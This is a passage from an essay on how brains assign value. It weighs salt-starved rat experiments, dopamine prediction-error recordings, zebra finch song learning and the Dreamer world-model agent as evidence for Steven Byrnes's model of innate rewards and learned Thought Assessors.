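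Each time the rat sees the lever and gets no salt, *r* is 0 and *V* moves a tenth of the way towards zero. After ten such trials, *V* is still about −0.35. It can approach zero, but it can't become positive until the rat tastes salt and enjoys it.

Now suppose the brain stores a forecast of salt, *ŝ*, which training has brought close to 1. An innate circuit multiplies the forecast by the body's present need for salt, *m*:

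value = *m* · *ŝ*

When a rat has plenty of sodium, *m* is −1 and the lever is worth −1. When sodium runs short, *m* becomes +1 and so does the lever's value, with no new learning, and the rats' behavior matched these values.

The result also rules out a simple version of Byrnes's model in which the only Thought Assessor forecasts valence. An assessor trained only on the disgusting taste would have forecast something bad. The model needs at least one other assessor that forecasts salt itself, and an innate circuit that can respond differently to the same forecast when the body's state changes.

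### Bodily state as an adjustment

The idea that bodily state and learned signals combine is older than these experiments. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a signal for food attracts a hungry animal for the same reason that the food tastes better to it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into an equation. Their model keeps the cached value but adjusts it with a factor *κ* (kappa), which depends on the state of the body. When the reward comes directly after the signal, the two versions of the model are

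value = *κ* · *r*  or  value = *r* + log *κ*

*κ* is always positive. It equals 1 when the body is in the same state as during training and rises above 1 when the animal's need is greater. The first version works well for hunger, which makes a good thing better. It fails for salt, because a *κ* of 5 would change the lever's value from −1 to −5, and a rat would run away harder the more it needed salt. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the second version for salt. If *κ* is 7.4, its natural logarithm is about 2, and adding that to the lever's value raises it from −1 to about +1.

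They could have let the multiplier become negative, but that would reverse the order of the animal's preferences. Here is an example with made-up values for three salt solutions:

| Solution | Value with normal sodium | Multiplied by −1 | With 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salty | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Very salty | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extremely salty | −3 | 3 | 1 |

Multiplication turns the worst solution into the best one. With addition, the least unpleasant solution remains the favourite, which Zhang and colleagues think is more realistic.

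However, the model doesn't explain how the brain identifies which signals to adjust. Each appetite has its own *κ*, which should apply only to signals for the matching reward. If one lever comes before salt and another comes before quinine, and both have a cached value of −1, the brain needs some other record of which lever leads to salt before it can adjust the right one. That record would already provide most of what a salt forecast would. Robinson and Berridge accept this point, and say that the change requires a memory of the salty taste as well as its past value.

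### Planning with a learned model

Dayan and Berridge start from that memory. They distinguish between *model-free* learning, which uses cached values, and *model-based* learning, in which an animal uses what it knows about the world to predict what will happen next. A model-based rat would see the lever, predict a salty taste and evaluate that taste. Most theorists had assumed that learning about signals such as the lever was only model-free. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the salt results require some form of model-based evaluation.

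An ordinary planner would still have got this wrong. It searches a tree of possible futures and looks up the value of the outcome at the end of each branch, usually from memory. These rats remembered intense saltiness only as nasty, so even a perfect plan would have ended in the wrong value. The planner needs a way to estimate how good an imagined taste would be now, with the body in a state it has never been in before.

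Some artificial planners can do this because the programmer lets them apply the true reward function to imagined situations. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes argues that a brain can't apply its reward function this way. Real rewards depend on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations in several old brain regions, and he doesn't see how the cortex could run all of that on an imagined situation.

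### A forecast for each innate reaction

In Byrnes's explanation, the signal from the salt receptors trains one Thought Assessor to predict salt. Remembering or imagining salt produces some of the same patterns of activity in the cortex as tasting it, so the assessor becomes active then too. It sends its prediction to an innate circuit, which triggers a reward if salt is expected and the body is short of it.

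In the circuit Byrnes first described, expecting salt was rewarding in itself, so a rat could get reward by sitting in a corner and daydreaming about salt. After readers objected, he changed the rule so that the reward follows *increases* in the expectation. The rat gets some reward when it first thinks of salt and more when the thought becomes a definite plan, but it is penalized for dropping the plan.

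He has since marked the essay as outdated because of other mistakes, including some about anatomy, and replaced it with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The new essay keeps the main idea that the forecast of salt is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, and only the Steering Subsystem's response to it changes. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes a similar system mathematically and uses it to explain some recordings from dopamine neurons. The system learns a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights each one by current need.

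Byrnes's account predicts that some neurons respond to the salt lever in the same way before and after the injections, while neurons further along the pathway change their response. Researchers could test this with electrodes. Ventral pallidum neurons would have to be in the second group, because they did not respond to the salt tone until the rats needed salt. Zhang and colleagues' equation does not require the first group, though their model could accommodate it. Byrnes's account also predicts that silencing the first group would make depleted rats lose interest in the lever but still enjoy the salt itself.

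### Thirsty rats that didn't know what they wanted

All three explanations can account for a rat that approaches a lever just before salt arrives. They differ more about actions that lead to a reward only after several steps.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty, strongly preferred the lever. So rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats seemed to need no such experience with salt.

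Byrnes thinks the main difference is how closely the reward followed the lever. The salt came the moment the lever withdrew, but a rat that had pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser and open its flap. He proposes that the forecast of a taste fades quickly over such steps, while the general forecast of valence extends much further back. On this view, when the thirsty rats thought about the lever, their innate circuits didn't receive a strong enough forecast of a drink.

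A finding from Balleine's first study supports him. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. A pure planner should have done less of both, since it has no reason to press the lever when it doesn't want the food.

In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas ran a similar test with salt. In Byrnes's simplified description, some rats pressed a lever to open a door to salt water while a door to plain water opened by itself, and for others the doors were swapped. When the researchers made the rats short of sodium, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. If the rats had been planning, the group whose lever had produced salt should have pressed more. Both groups pressed more when they needed sodium, and more still if they had tasted more salt during training. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself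 made the rats expect salt, which left them generally excited, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

These results fit a planner that relies on remembered values, but such a planner would need another mechanism for the salt lever. Zhang and colleagues' equation also predicts some effect of distance, at least in its multiplicative version, because *κ* changes only the next reward. They tested this by giving rats two signals in a row before sugar, and amphetamine mainly increased the ventral pallidum's response to the second signal.

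The experiments differ both in distance and in whether they required an action. To separate the two, researchers could repeat Robinson and Berridge's procedure, with no action required, in groups with a gap of zero, two or ten seconds between the lever and the salt. They would use only rats that had learned to avoid the lever. If Byrnes is right, a longer gap should leave the avoidance intact but weaken the sudden attraction when the rats run short of sodium. If the rats plan and can evaluate an imagined taste, the attraction should remain at longer gaps, provided they still expect salt.

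A human example complicates Byrnes's proposal. Dickinson once ate watermelon in Sicily, drank too much wine and threw up. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got close enough to see it. This is what Byrnes would expect, but in January 2026 he admitted that he had oversimplified. After gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at the mere thought of it, so some bodily forecasts have a longer range than the theory first allowed. If each forecast can have its own range, the theory becomes harder to refute, unless researchers measure the range of the salt forecast in one experiment and use it to predict the result of another.

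### How new the need was

The argument against a cached value depends on the rats never having been short of sodium, which Byrnes doubts. Ordinary rats may run slightly short now and then, and their food contains some salt. A learned predictor that took bodily state into account could have learned that salty things are good when sodium is low, and generalised from mild saltiness and mild need to extreme versions of both. Byrnes doesn't favour this explanation, but he thinks it worth checking.

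When Shipley and Colwill repeated the thirst experiment in 1996, their rats also wanted the sugar water without having drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they used an equally weak solution. The weak solution probably tasted much like plain water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives.

To rule this out for salt, researchers could feed young rats a diet that doesn't taste salty and supply a steady amount of sodium through a stomach tube. The rats would first taste salt during training, when they would find it disgusting, and would first run short of sodium on the day of the test. If they still approached the lever, they could not have learned to do so from earlier shortages.

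### From a lever to an abstract signal

Taken at face value, the experiment is strong evidence that an innate circuit can score a learned prediction according to the animal's current need. The value inference requires this mechanism. A learner with only a cached value would almost certainly have failed the test.

The rat result is much less useful for deciding between Byrnes's theory and its usual rivals. In the 2020 essay, he imagines Steven Pinker explaining the rats' behaviour with a "diet module" that has built-in knowledge of food and taste. Such a module could produce the same behaviour. The innate values that Zuker's team found in the taste cortex could also produce it, if the lever activated a memory of salt there. The result is also compatible with the view that human motives come from culture.

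Byrnes was interested in the rats because evolution had given them a goal that worked the first time they needed it. He suggested that programmers might copy the method by training a module to find the internal activity that predicts some labelled signal, and rewarding the AGI based on the module's output. But the method needs a sensor to supply the label, so this experiment, like the taste experiments in mice, does not change conclusion B.

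The lever was also a very simple signal. A metal object and a sound activate much the same sensory neurons each time, so even a crude predictor could learn what they mean. Debt and dishonesty, by contrast, look different on every occasion. Researchers could test whether a forecast can attach to something more abstract by using a relation between two sounds as the signal instead of a particular object.

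In training, a speaker would play two sounds in a row. If they matched, the rat would get intensely salty water. Otherwise it would get nothing. A separate light would come before quinine. After training with many pairs, the researchers would check that the rats moved away from the speaker when they heard *new* matching pairs but not new mismatched ones. Rats that passed would have learned the relation rather than a list of sounds. The researchers would then make these rats short of sodium for the first time and play more new pairs, without any liquid.

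If the rats approached the speaker after matching pairs, but not after mismatched pairs or the light, they must have learned to expect salt from the matching itself. If they approached after familiar matching pairs but still retreated from new ones, they would have learned to treat matching as bad without learning to expect salt from it. Byrnes could explain that second result, since he thinks the predictors for particular bodily reactions are much smaller than the one for valence, and a small predictor may not recognise abstract patterns. But it would weaken his explanation of human motives, which needs innate reactions such as shame to attach to situations with little in common on the surface.

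Neurons in the auditory system often respond less to a repeated sound, which might let a rat detect matching pairs without any abstract concept. A harder version of the experiment would match a sound with a flash of light of the same length. The outcome would still be a taste with its own receptor, so the experiment would test whether a rat can learn to attach an innate value to an abstract concept, not whether it could value that concept from birth.

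## Recordings of value signals for things never directly rewarded

A rat that approaches a lever evidently wants something, but its behavior doesn't show which part of its brain made the lever attractive. To find out, researchers record neurons, and many start with dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles the reward prediction error.

### One burst, two possible sources

The error at each moment is

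*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next state) − *V*(state)

Here *r* is the reward that arrives at that moment. *V*(state) is the future reward the animal expected from its old situation, and *V*(next state) is what it expects from the new one. The discount factor *γ*, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a thirsty rat hears a tone and gets a drop of juice a moment later. Let the juice be worth 1 and *γ* be 0.9. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the rat expects almost no reward just before the tone and no more reward once the juice has arrived.

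| Trial | Value of the tone | Error at the tone | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Dopamine neurons behave much like this. At first they fire when the juice arrives. Later they fire when the tone starts, and they pause if the juice doesn't come. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, adds that their firing tracks how much the animal values a reward rather than its physical size, and that punishment affects them only slightly when experimenters use proper controls.

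The reward inference is about *r*, which it attributes to innate circuits, and the value inference is about *V*, which the animal learns, but a dopamine neuron's firing reflects only the total of the two. If the neuron fires at something that has never come with a reward, an innate circuit may favour that thing, or the animal may have learned that it leads to something good. An experiment has to rule out one of these explanations before it can support the other.

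### A sound that had never come with milk

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) gave 14 rats an indirect reason to value a sound. For two days, the rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no reward. Over the next five or six days, they got flavoured milk during B and nothing during D. Finally, they heard A and C without milk.

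The rats spent more time with their heads in the food cup during A than during C. They had apparently combined two things they knew, that A leads to B and that B leads to milk.

A rat with only cached values could not have done this. When it heard A followed by B, neither sound had any value, so every error was zero and A's value stayed at zero. A was no longer being played when B later became valuable, so A's value could not rise then either.

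The dopamine neurons nevertheless responded to A. In the final test, the researchers recorded 52 cells that were probably dopamine neurons. These cells fired more at the start of A than of C, and more at the start of B than of D. Cells that distinguished B from D more strongly also tended to distinguish A from C more strongly (correlation 0.63). An innate liking for one of the sounds can't explain the result, because the researchers varied which sound served as A and which as C. The rats had also heard both equally often, so neither was more novel.

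One alternative is that B reminded the rats of A while they were drinking the milk, which let A gain a cached value through memory. Sadacca and colleagues tried to prevent this by always playing A before B, since animals generally learn to expect what comes after a sound, not what came before it. They also played B without A many times. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory provides better evidence against this alternative. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during the final test abolished the rats' response to A but left their response to B intact. If A had gained a cached value, the response to A should have survived too.

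*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with fluorescent sensors that measure dopamine release. Six control rats responded more to A than to C, but eight rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex did not. Both groups preferred B to D. The silencing also selectively affected the inference-dependent part of the dopamine signal in the nucleus accumbens.

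Knowledge in the cortex can therefore change a dopamine signal without any new reward, as the value inference requires. In Byrnes's terms, A makes the rat think of milk, and a Thought Assessor scores that thought. But a planner that imagines milk and looks up its remembered value would produce the same recordings, so the experiment doesn't favour his circuit over such a planner.

Another finding is hard to reconcile with his account. Sadacca and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a shortage of sodium did not immediately change how much dopamine was released in response to a learned signal. If dopamine tracked the rats' current valuation, it should have changed as quickly as their behaviour did in the salt-lever experiment. They suggest that dopamine release in the accumbens may follow different rules from the firing of dopamine neurons, or that different targets may receive different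 information.

### Tea jelly and dangerous tools

People can also value combinations they have never encountered. In 2013, researchers in London and Oxford created 13 new foods from familiar ingredients, including tea jelly and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Nineteen people looked at the foods without tasting or smelling them, then chose between pairs in a brain scanner. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, rose with the value of the chosen food.

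To find out how people arrived at these values, the researchers used the fact that neurons usually respond less when they have just been active. If thinking of tea jelly uses some of the same neurons as thinking of tea, it should cause less activity right after tea than right after avocado. It did, in the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, but mainly in the first third of the session. The effect was weaker in 20 other people who had tasted each new food once beforehand. The brain seems to evaluate a new food by recalling its ingredients together, and to rely less on this after one taste or after imagining the food repeatedly.

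Genes could not have specified a value for tea jelly in advance, so this fits the value inference well. But it rules out the simplest kind of Thought Assessor, one that only adds up weighted inputs. If tea scores 2 and jelly scores 3, such an assessor gives tea jelly a 5. With an assessor like that, anyone who likes gravy and ice cream would also enjoy them together. Either the assessor is more complicated, or the cortex represents the combination with a pattern that differs from the sum of the patterns for its ingredients.

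Fear can spread through learned categories too. Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues showed people pictures of animals and tools, and gave mild shocks after some of the pictures from one category. No picture appeared twice, yet people came to expect shocks and sweat more when they saw new pictures from that category. The result for tools is better evidence that fear can attach to learned concepts, because it is much harder to argue that evolution gave us a concept of tools than a concept of animals.

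Tools often have similar shapes, so visual resemblance could explain some of the effect. A later experiment by Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy suggests it can't explain everything. Fear spread from typical members of a category to unusual ones, but not the reverse. Resemblance alone should spread fear equally well in both directions. The participants may simply have noticed that tools came with shocks and become nervous when they saw one. Byrnes could accept that explanation, because he thinks assessors respond to conscious thoughts. But the explanation leaves open whether the brain needs a separate predictor for fear or can produce the fear through general reasoning.

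In 2019, Florian Mormann and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in people who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. Neurons in the left amygdala tracked the value people placed on pictured items, even when the task had nothing to do with value. We would expect this if the brain has an assessor that automatically scores every thought. But the patients had been learning what they liked for years, and the amygdala contains innate circuits as well as learned ones. These neurons could be producing the forecast, receiving it from elsewhere or taking part in the reaction to it.

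### Errors in a finch's own song

Tea jelly and dangerous tools get their value from food and shocks. A young zebra finch's motive for practising its song is harder to identify, because it gets no food for singing well. A male memorises an adult's song during his first weeks, then practises until he can copy it, and his song settles at about 90 days of age.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to mistakes in a bird's song. On about 44% of the times an adult male sang one chosen syllable, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over it, so that the bird seemed to have sung it wrongly.

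The team recorded 125 neurons in 26 birds and found 17 that responded to these apparent errors. On average, their firing fell by 75% after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, their firing rose by 77% at the moment the distortion would have occurred. The 17 included 13 of the 14 neurons confirmed to send fibres to Area X, a structure finches need for learning songs.

The response also depended on what the bird had reason to expect. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected values are about 0.5 and 0.8. A clean version should then produce an error of +0.5 for the first syllable and +0.2 for the second. Firing rose by 67% and 22%, which is close to the predicted ratio.

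Distorting the syllables should have produced errors of −0.5 for one and −0.8 for the other, but firing fell by about the same amount for both, 59% and 63%. Dopamine neurons that respond to food also distinguish poorly between small and large disappointments, perhaps because they already fire slowly and their firing rate can't fall below zero.

A noise that birds dislike could cause similar pauses, so the researchers played recordings of clean and distorted song to birds that weren't singing. The same neurons responded no differently to the two. The snippet was bad only when it spoiled something the bird was trying to sing. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), in which members of the team explain the work, a finch judges its song against both the stored template it is trying to match and the quality it expects from its recent practice. In the formula,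 the template helps to set *r* and the expected quality is *V*.

These adults had already learned their songs. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X of six young males from day 61 to day 100. They couldn't read a bird's memory of his tutor, so they used the song he eventually sang as the standard. They scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the final version, relative to the previous 11 attempts. For all 25 syllables, dopamine was higher after the closest attempts than after the most distant ones. Later attempts also tended to shift in the direction that had come with more dopamine.

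This is only a correlation, but other experiments suggest that dopamine causes some of the learning. Researchers activated dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports that Bengalese finches with depleted dopamine had trouble correcting artificial errors in their songs.

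### Whether a reward can be innate if it depends on memory

A songbird's genes don't encode its tutor's song, so the reward for singing it correctly must depend on a memory. This seems to contradict the reward inference.

One answer is that the bird learns the song but has an innate drive to copy it. The genome could provide a rule, roughly "match the song you memorised", without specifying the song. Asterisk takes this view, saying that the finch has an instinct to copy older birds and that its brain first builds something like a Thought Assessor to judge how well the songs match. The genome also seems to specify part of the song. In 2016, Makoto Araki and colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned Bengalese syllables but spaced them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

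The Thought Assessor part of this answer is incomplete because the young finch's brain would need an innate signal for the assessor to predict. Perhaps the brainstem responds when an adult male sings nearby, and the assessor learns which sounds go with that response. The finch's own song would then activate the assessor more strongly as it came to resemble the tutor's. A recording of a good performance should activate it too, but the dopamine neurons did not respond differently to good and distorted recordings. The theory must therefore include a gate that lets the signal through only while the bird sings. Such a gate is plausible, since several auditory areas respond to distortion only during singing, and the error signals weaken when a male sings to a potential mate.

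The other answer is that the finch learns the reward itself. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, describe how this might work in a preprint. Their model combines the sound the bird hears with a timing signal from a region that helps control singing. While the young bird listens to his tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the sound expected at each moment. If *a* is the incoming sound and *p* is the learned cancelling signal, what remains is

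error = *a* − *p*

When the bird later sings the right note, *p* cancels it and little activity remains, but more remains after a wrong note. Gong and colleagues compared several versions of this circuit with recordings from finches, and the version that learned through its inhibitory neurons matched best. They also used the circuit's output to train a simple program, which learned to copy real songs.

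In this model, a learned forebrain circuit supplies the reward signal, so the reward inference is false if it means that the genome specifies every detail of the circuits that compute reward. But the model still needs something innate to make a mismatch bad. The genome can do this without encoding the song, by specifying a connection from the circuit that detects mismatches to the dopamine neurons, so that mismatches reduce the neurons' firing. This connection resembles the labelled line for sweet taste, but it signals a mismatch with the memorised song.

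The weaker claim, that every motive has an innate source, therefore survives, but the stronger claim, that innate circuits determine what is rewarding without help from memory, does not. This brings the reward inference closer to the rival view that people acquire motives from their culture. If children had an innate drive to resemble the adults they remember, in their aims as well as their accents, culture would supply nearly all the content of those aims, and the drive would be very hard to distinguish from imitation without one. Nobody has found a circuit for such a drive in humans, but the finch shows that a similar circuit can evolve for song.

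### Other explanations of dopamine

Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals an error in predicted reward at all. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals learn what causes important events. In their theory, an animal that gets a reward looks back to see what came before it. A cue is a promising candidate if it precedes rewards more often than its overall frequency would predict. In simplified form, the animal compares

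*P*(cue | reward) with *P*(cue)

In one test, mice got drops of sugar water at random times. The usual formula predicts that the dopamine response will stay the same, or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the response grew.

Lechen Qian and colleagues later designed an experiment to distinguish looking back from predicting forward. Suppose sugar follows each of 100 tones, and the researchers add 100 extra drops of sugar. The tone now precedes only half of all rewards, whether the extra drops come unannounced or follow a different cue. An animal that only looked back should therefore value the tone equally in both cases. But for an animal that predicts forward, unannounced sugar raises *V*(state) while it waits, so the tone brings less of an improvement. They found that unannounced rewards weakened the association more than cued ones did.

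*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a paper from January 2026, defends the looking-back theory. It suggests that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. A drop of sugar after the second cue would then support the general association between cues and sugar, which would protect what the mice had learned about the tone. This could explain the result, but it needs a direct test. If the explanation is right, the protection should mostly disappear when researchers use two cues that mice rarely treat as alike.

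Byrnes's reward inference could hold under either theory, because both require some events to matter to the animal before it has learned anything about them. The choice between theories affects the value inference more. Thought Assessors learn by correcting forecasts, so if brains learn mostly by looking back instead, Byrnes would need a different learning rule.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a kind of dopamine signal that seems to ignore reward. Their mice learned to go to one side after high tones and to the other after low tones. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved, and the researchers think it signals

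action prediction error = action taken − action predicted

If a mouse predicts a right turn with a probability of 0.8 and then turns right, the error is 0.2. As expected, the signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar tone. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not change it. Stimulating dopamine release there as mice made a choice made them more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulating the ventral striatum, where dopamine does follow reward, had no such effect. Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, had already proposed separate errors for rewards and habits.

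So an animal can become more likely to do something just because it has done it before. But Greenstreet and colleagues found that these errors can't by themselves teach a mouse which choice is rewarded, which limits their importance for the reward inference. They stabilise choices the mouse already favours because of ordinary reward errors. An action that began as imitation might also become a habit this way, which would give the cultural view a mechanism that needs no reward. But a habit of repeating a movement doesn't explain a goal like justice, because someone who wants justice will look for a new way to get it when the old one fails.

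The results from Costa and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the standard formula, because some of their dopamine errors occurred before the rats had learned to expect food from any of the sounds. When the rats first heard the pairs, dopamine rose at the start of every sound. This response shrank with repetition, and faster for B and D, which the preceding sounds predicted. The researchers then reversed the order in five other rats, and the responses to B and D returned at once. Dopamine seemed to track how surprising the sounds were, even though they had no value to the rats.

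A theory with several reward signals explains part of this broader pattern. For example, *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* concerns errors about *which* reward arrives rather than how good it is, and a brain with a separate predictor for each kind of reward could produce them. But Costa and colleagues point out that such theories don't predict errors about neutral sounds. They think dopamine may be a general teaching signal, which would mean it helps train the world model as well as values.

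Byrnes could instead say that surprise is innately rewarding and include it in *r*. This is plausible because many animals are curious, but he would need to test it independently. If surprise is rewarding, rats should press a lever more often when it plays unpredictable sounds than when it plays the same sounds in a fixed order.

### How to find the source of a value

In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs, published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel in response to images and got a drink for correct responses. Activity changed across much of the brain when the reward arrived.

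That doesn't mean most of the brain calculates reward. A mouse that gets a drink also licks, swallows and becomes more alert, and each of these affects many neurons. Even activity that does follow value might be a copy of a signal from elsewhere. So even a strong correlation between a neuron's activity and value doesn't show where the value signal comes from.

To find out, researchers would have to silence a region and record from dopamine neurons at the same time. The formula predicts different results depending on what the region contributes:

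| Moment of silencing | If the region supplies *r* | If the region supplies *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected milk arrives | The burst disappears | The burst remains |
| A trained cue starts | The burst remains at first | The burst disappears |

The effects marked "at first" should change over time, which provides a further check. If the milk no longer produced *r*, a trained rat would keep getting negative errors and gradually lose interest in the cue, even though it was still drinking the milk. Silencing a region that supplied *V* would instead make the rat treat even expected milk as a surprise. In the experiments with sounds, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex affected A but not B, which matches neither column. This region seems to supply knowledge that connects one sound to another.

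Such an experiment in adults would locate *r* without showing that it is innate. To test whether it is, researchers could raise young mice on an unsweetened diet, silence the cortex in half of them, and record from their dopamine neurons when they first taste sugar. Byrnes should expect a burst of firing in both groups. If the burst disappeared in the mice with a silenced cortex, he would have to explain why an innate reward depends on a region that he thinks starts out useless. He could appeal to the taste cortex's innate connections, but only if silencing that small area alone abolished the burst.

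Finches could provide a test for rewards that depend on memory. Part of a finch's auditory system sends fibres to dopamine neurons. When researchers activate these fibres each time an adult sings a syllable at a particular pitch, the bird learns to avoid that pitch. Researchers could repeat the experiment in males that have never heard a tutor. If those birds also avoid the pitch, the genome probably determines that activity in this pathway is bad, and tutoring only determines which notes cause it. If they don't, and the pathway has developed normally in other respects, finches may also have to learn that mistakes are bad.

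## Artificial agents with a written reward and a learned model

Researchers can read an artificial agent's reward function because a programmer wrote it, whereas in a finch or a mouse they have to search for the source of the reward. Experiments on artificial agents can show whether the design that Byrnes attributes to the brain works, and what an agent with that design ends up pursuing. Because the programmer supplies the reward function, these experiments can't show that the brain has an innate one.

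### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is a well-known example of the design. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which has three neural networks that learn together as the agent plays a game or controls a simulated robot. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses actions.

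The world model compresses each image into a short code. It combines the codes with a running memory and uses the agent's last action to predict the next code. It also predicts the reward and whether the game will continue. Another part of the network, the decoder, tries to redraw the original image from the code. Training reduces the total

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 · representation

The prediction term measures errors in the redrawn image and in the predictions of the reward and of whether the game continues. The dynamics term measures how far the predicted code is from the code of the actual image. The representation term penalizes codes that are hard to predict. Its weight is small because the easiest codes to predict would leave out most of the detail.

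The agent then practises in its imagination. It takes a moment from its stored experience, and the actor and world model continue from there for up to 16 imaginary steps. The critic learns to predict a return, *R*, at each step. While the game continues, this is

*R*(now) = *r* + *γ* [(1 − *λ*) *v* + *λR*(next step)]

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *v* is the critic's estimate and *γ* is the discount factor, which is 0.997 in Dreamer. The parameter *λ*, a number between zero and one, sets how much weight the rest of the imagined sequence gets compared with the critic's estimate. When an imagined action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to choose it. The actor also gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring.

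These equations make it easy to check Byrnes's claim that MuZero would act at random for ever if its reward were always zero. The same would be true of Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues made its reward predictor and critic start out predicting zero because they found that random starting values could produce large imaginary rewards and delay learning. If no reward ever came, both would keep predicting zero, and only the bonus for unpredictability would affect the actor. The world model would still learn whatever random actions can reveal, even though the agent would not be pursuing anything.

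### What Dreamer can do

The third version of Dreamer matched or beat specialised programs on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots, using the same settings for all of them. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. Getting a diamond requires obtaining a series of other items first, and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. All ten Dreamer agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any examples of human play. Each trained for nine days on a single graphics processor.

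The researchers made the game somewhat easier by letting the agent craft items with single commands and break blocks faster than usual. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper on a modified version of the agent, notes that Dreamer gets a diamond only occasionally. Its 100 million steps of training equal about 2,800 full half-hour games. Someone who believes in evolutionary pretraining could reasonably say that a brain starting from nothing would need too much practice. But the comparison doesn't show how much of a person's head start is innate, because someone trying Minecraft for the first time has already spent years learning about objects, space and tools.

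In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues prevented either reward and value predictions or image reconstruction from shaping the world model's representations. Performance depended mostly on reconstructing the input images, which doesn't involve reward. An agent can therefore learn most of what it needs to know about its world through prediction and use reward mainly to decide what to do with that knowledge. Byrnes thinks the cortex and the Steering Subsystem divide the work in the same way.

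Dreamer's success is still weak evidence about the brain, because engineers could have built it whether or not the cortex learns from scratch. It mainly weakens the argument that learning from scratch is too feeble to produce complicated behaviour. The match with Byrnes's model is also only partial:

| Part of Dreamer | Closest part of Byrnes's model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Cortex | Predicting reward also shapes Dreamer's codes |
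| Written reward | Innate drives | Dreamer gets a single number |
| Reward predictor | Thought Assessors for salt, tears and so on | Dreamer has one predictor instead of hundreds |
| Critic | Thought Assessor for valence | Dreamer uses it for training, not for choosing between thoughts |
| Imagined sequences | Thinking about a plan | Dreamer doesn't imagine anything before it acts |

Dreamer would probably fail the test that the salt-starved rats passed, because it has only one reward predictor. Like a single cached value, that predictor would have learned only that salt was bad. Even adding the agent's sodium level as an input wouldn't help much, because the predictor would never have been trained on a low reading. Programmers could give a second agent a separate predictor for salt and a written rule that combines that predictor's forecast with the agent's current need. If only the second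 agent approached the salt lever, that would at least show that Byrnes's explanation of the rats can work in a complete agent.

The discount factor exposes a bigger gap. A reward *n* steps away counts for 0.997ⁿ of its full value. At 20 steps a second, a reward about 12 seconds away counts for half (0.997²³¹ ≈ 0.5), and one five minutes away counts for practically nothing. The reward for a diamond is therefore discounted too heavily to motivate this agent to chop down a tree 20 minutes earlier, so the agent relies on rewards for the 12 items along the way. People save for retirement without anyone rewarding them every few seconds. Dreamer doesn't show how innate rewards could produce long-term aims like this, which matter most for AGI.

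### A world model that comes before the reward

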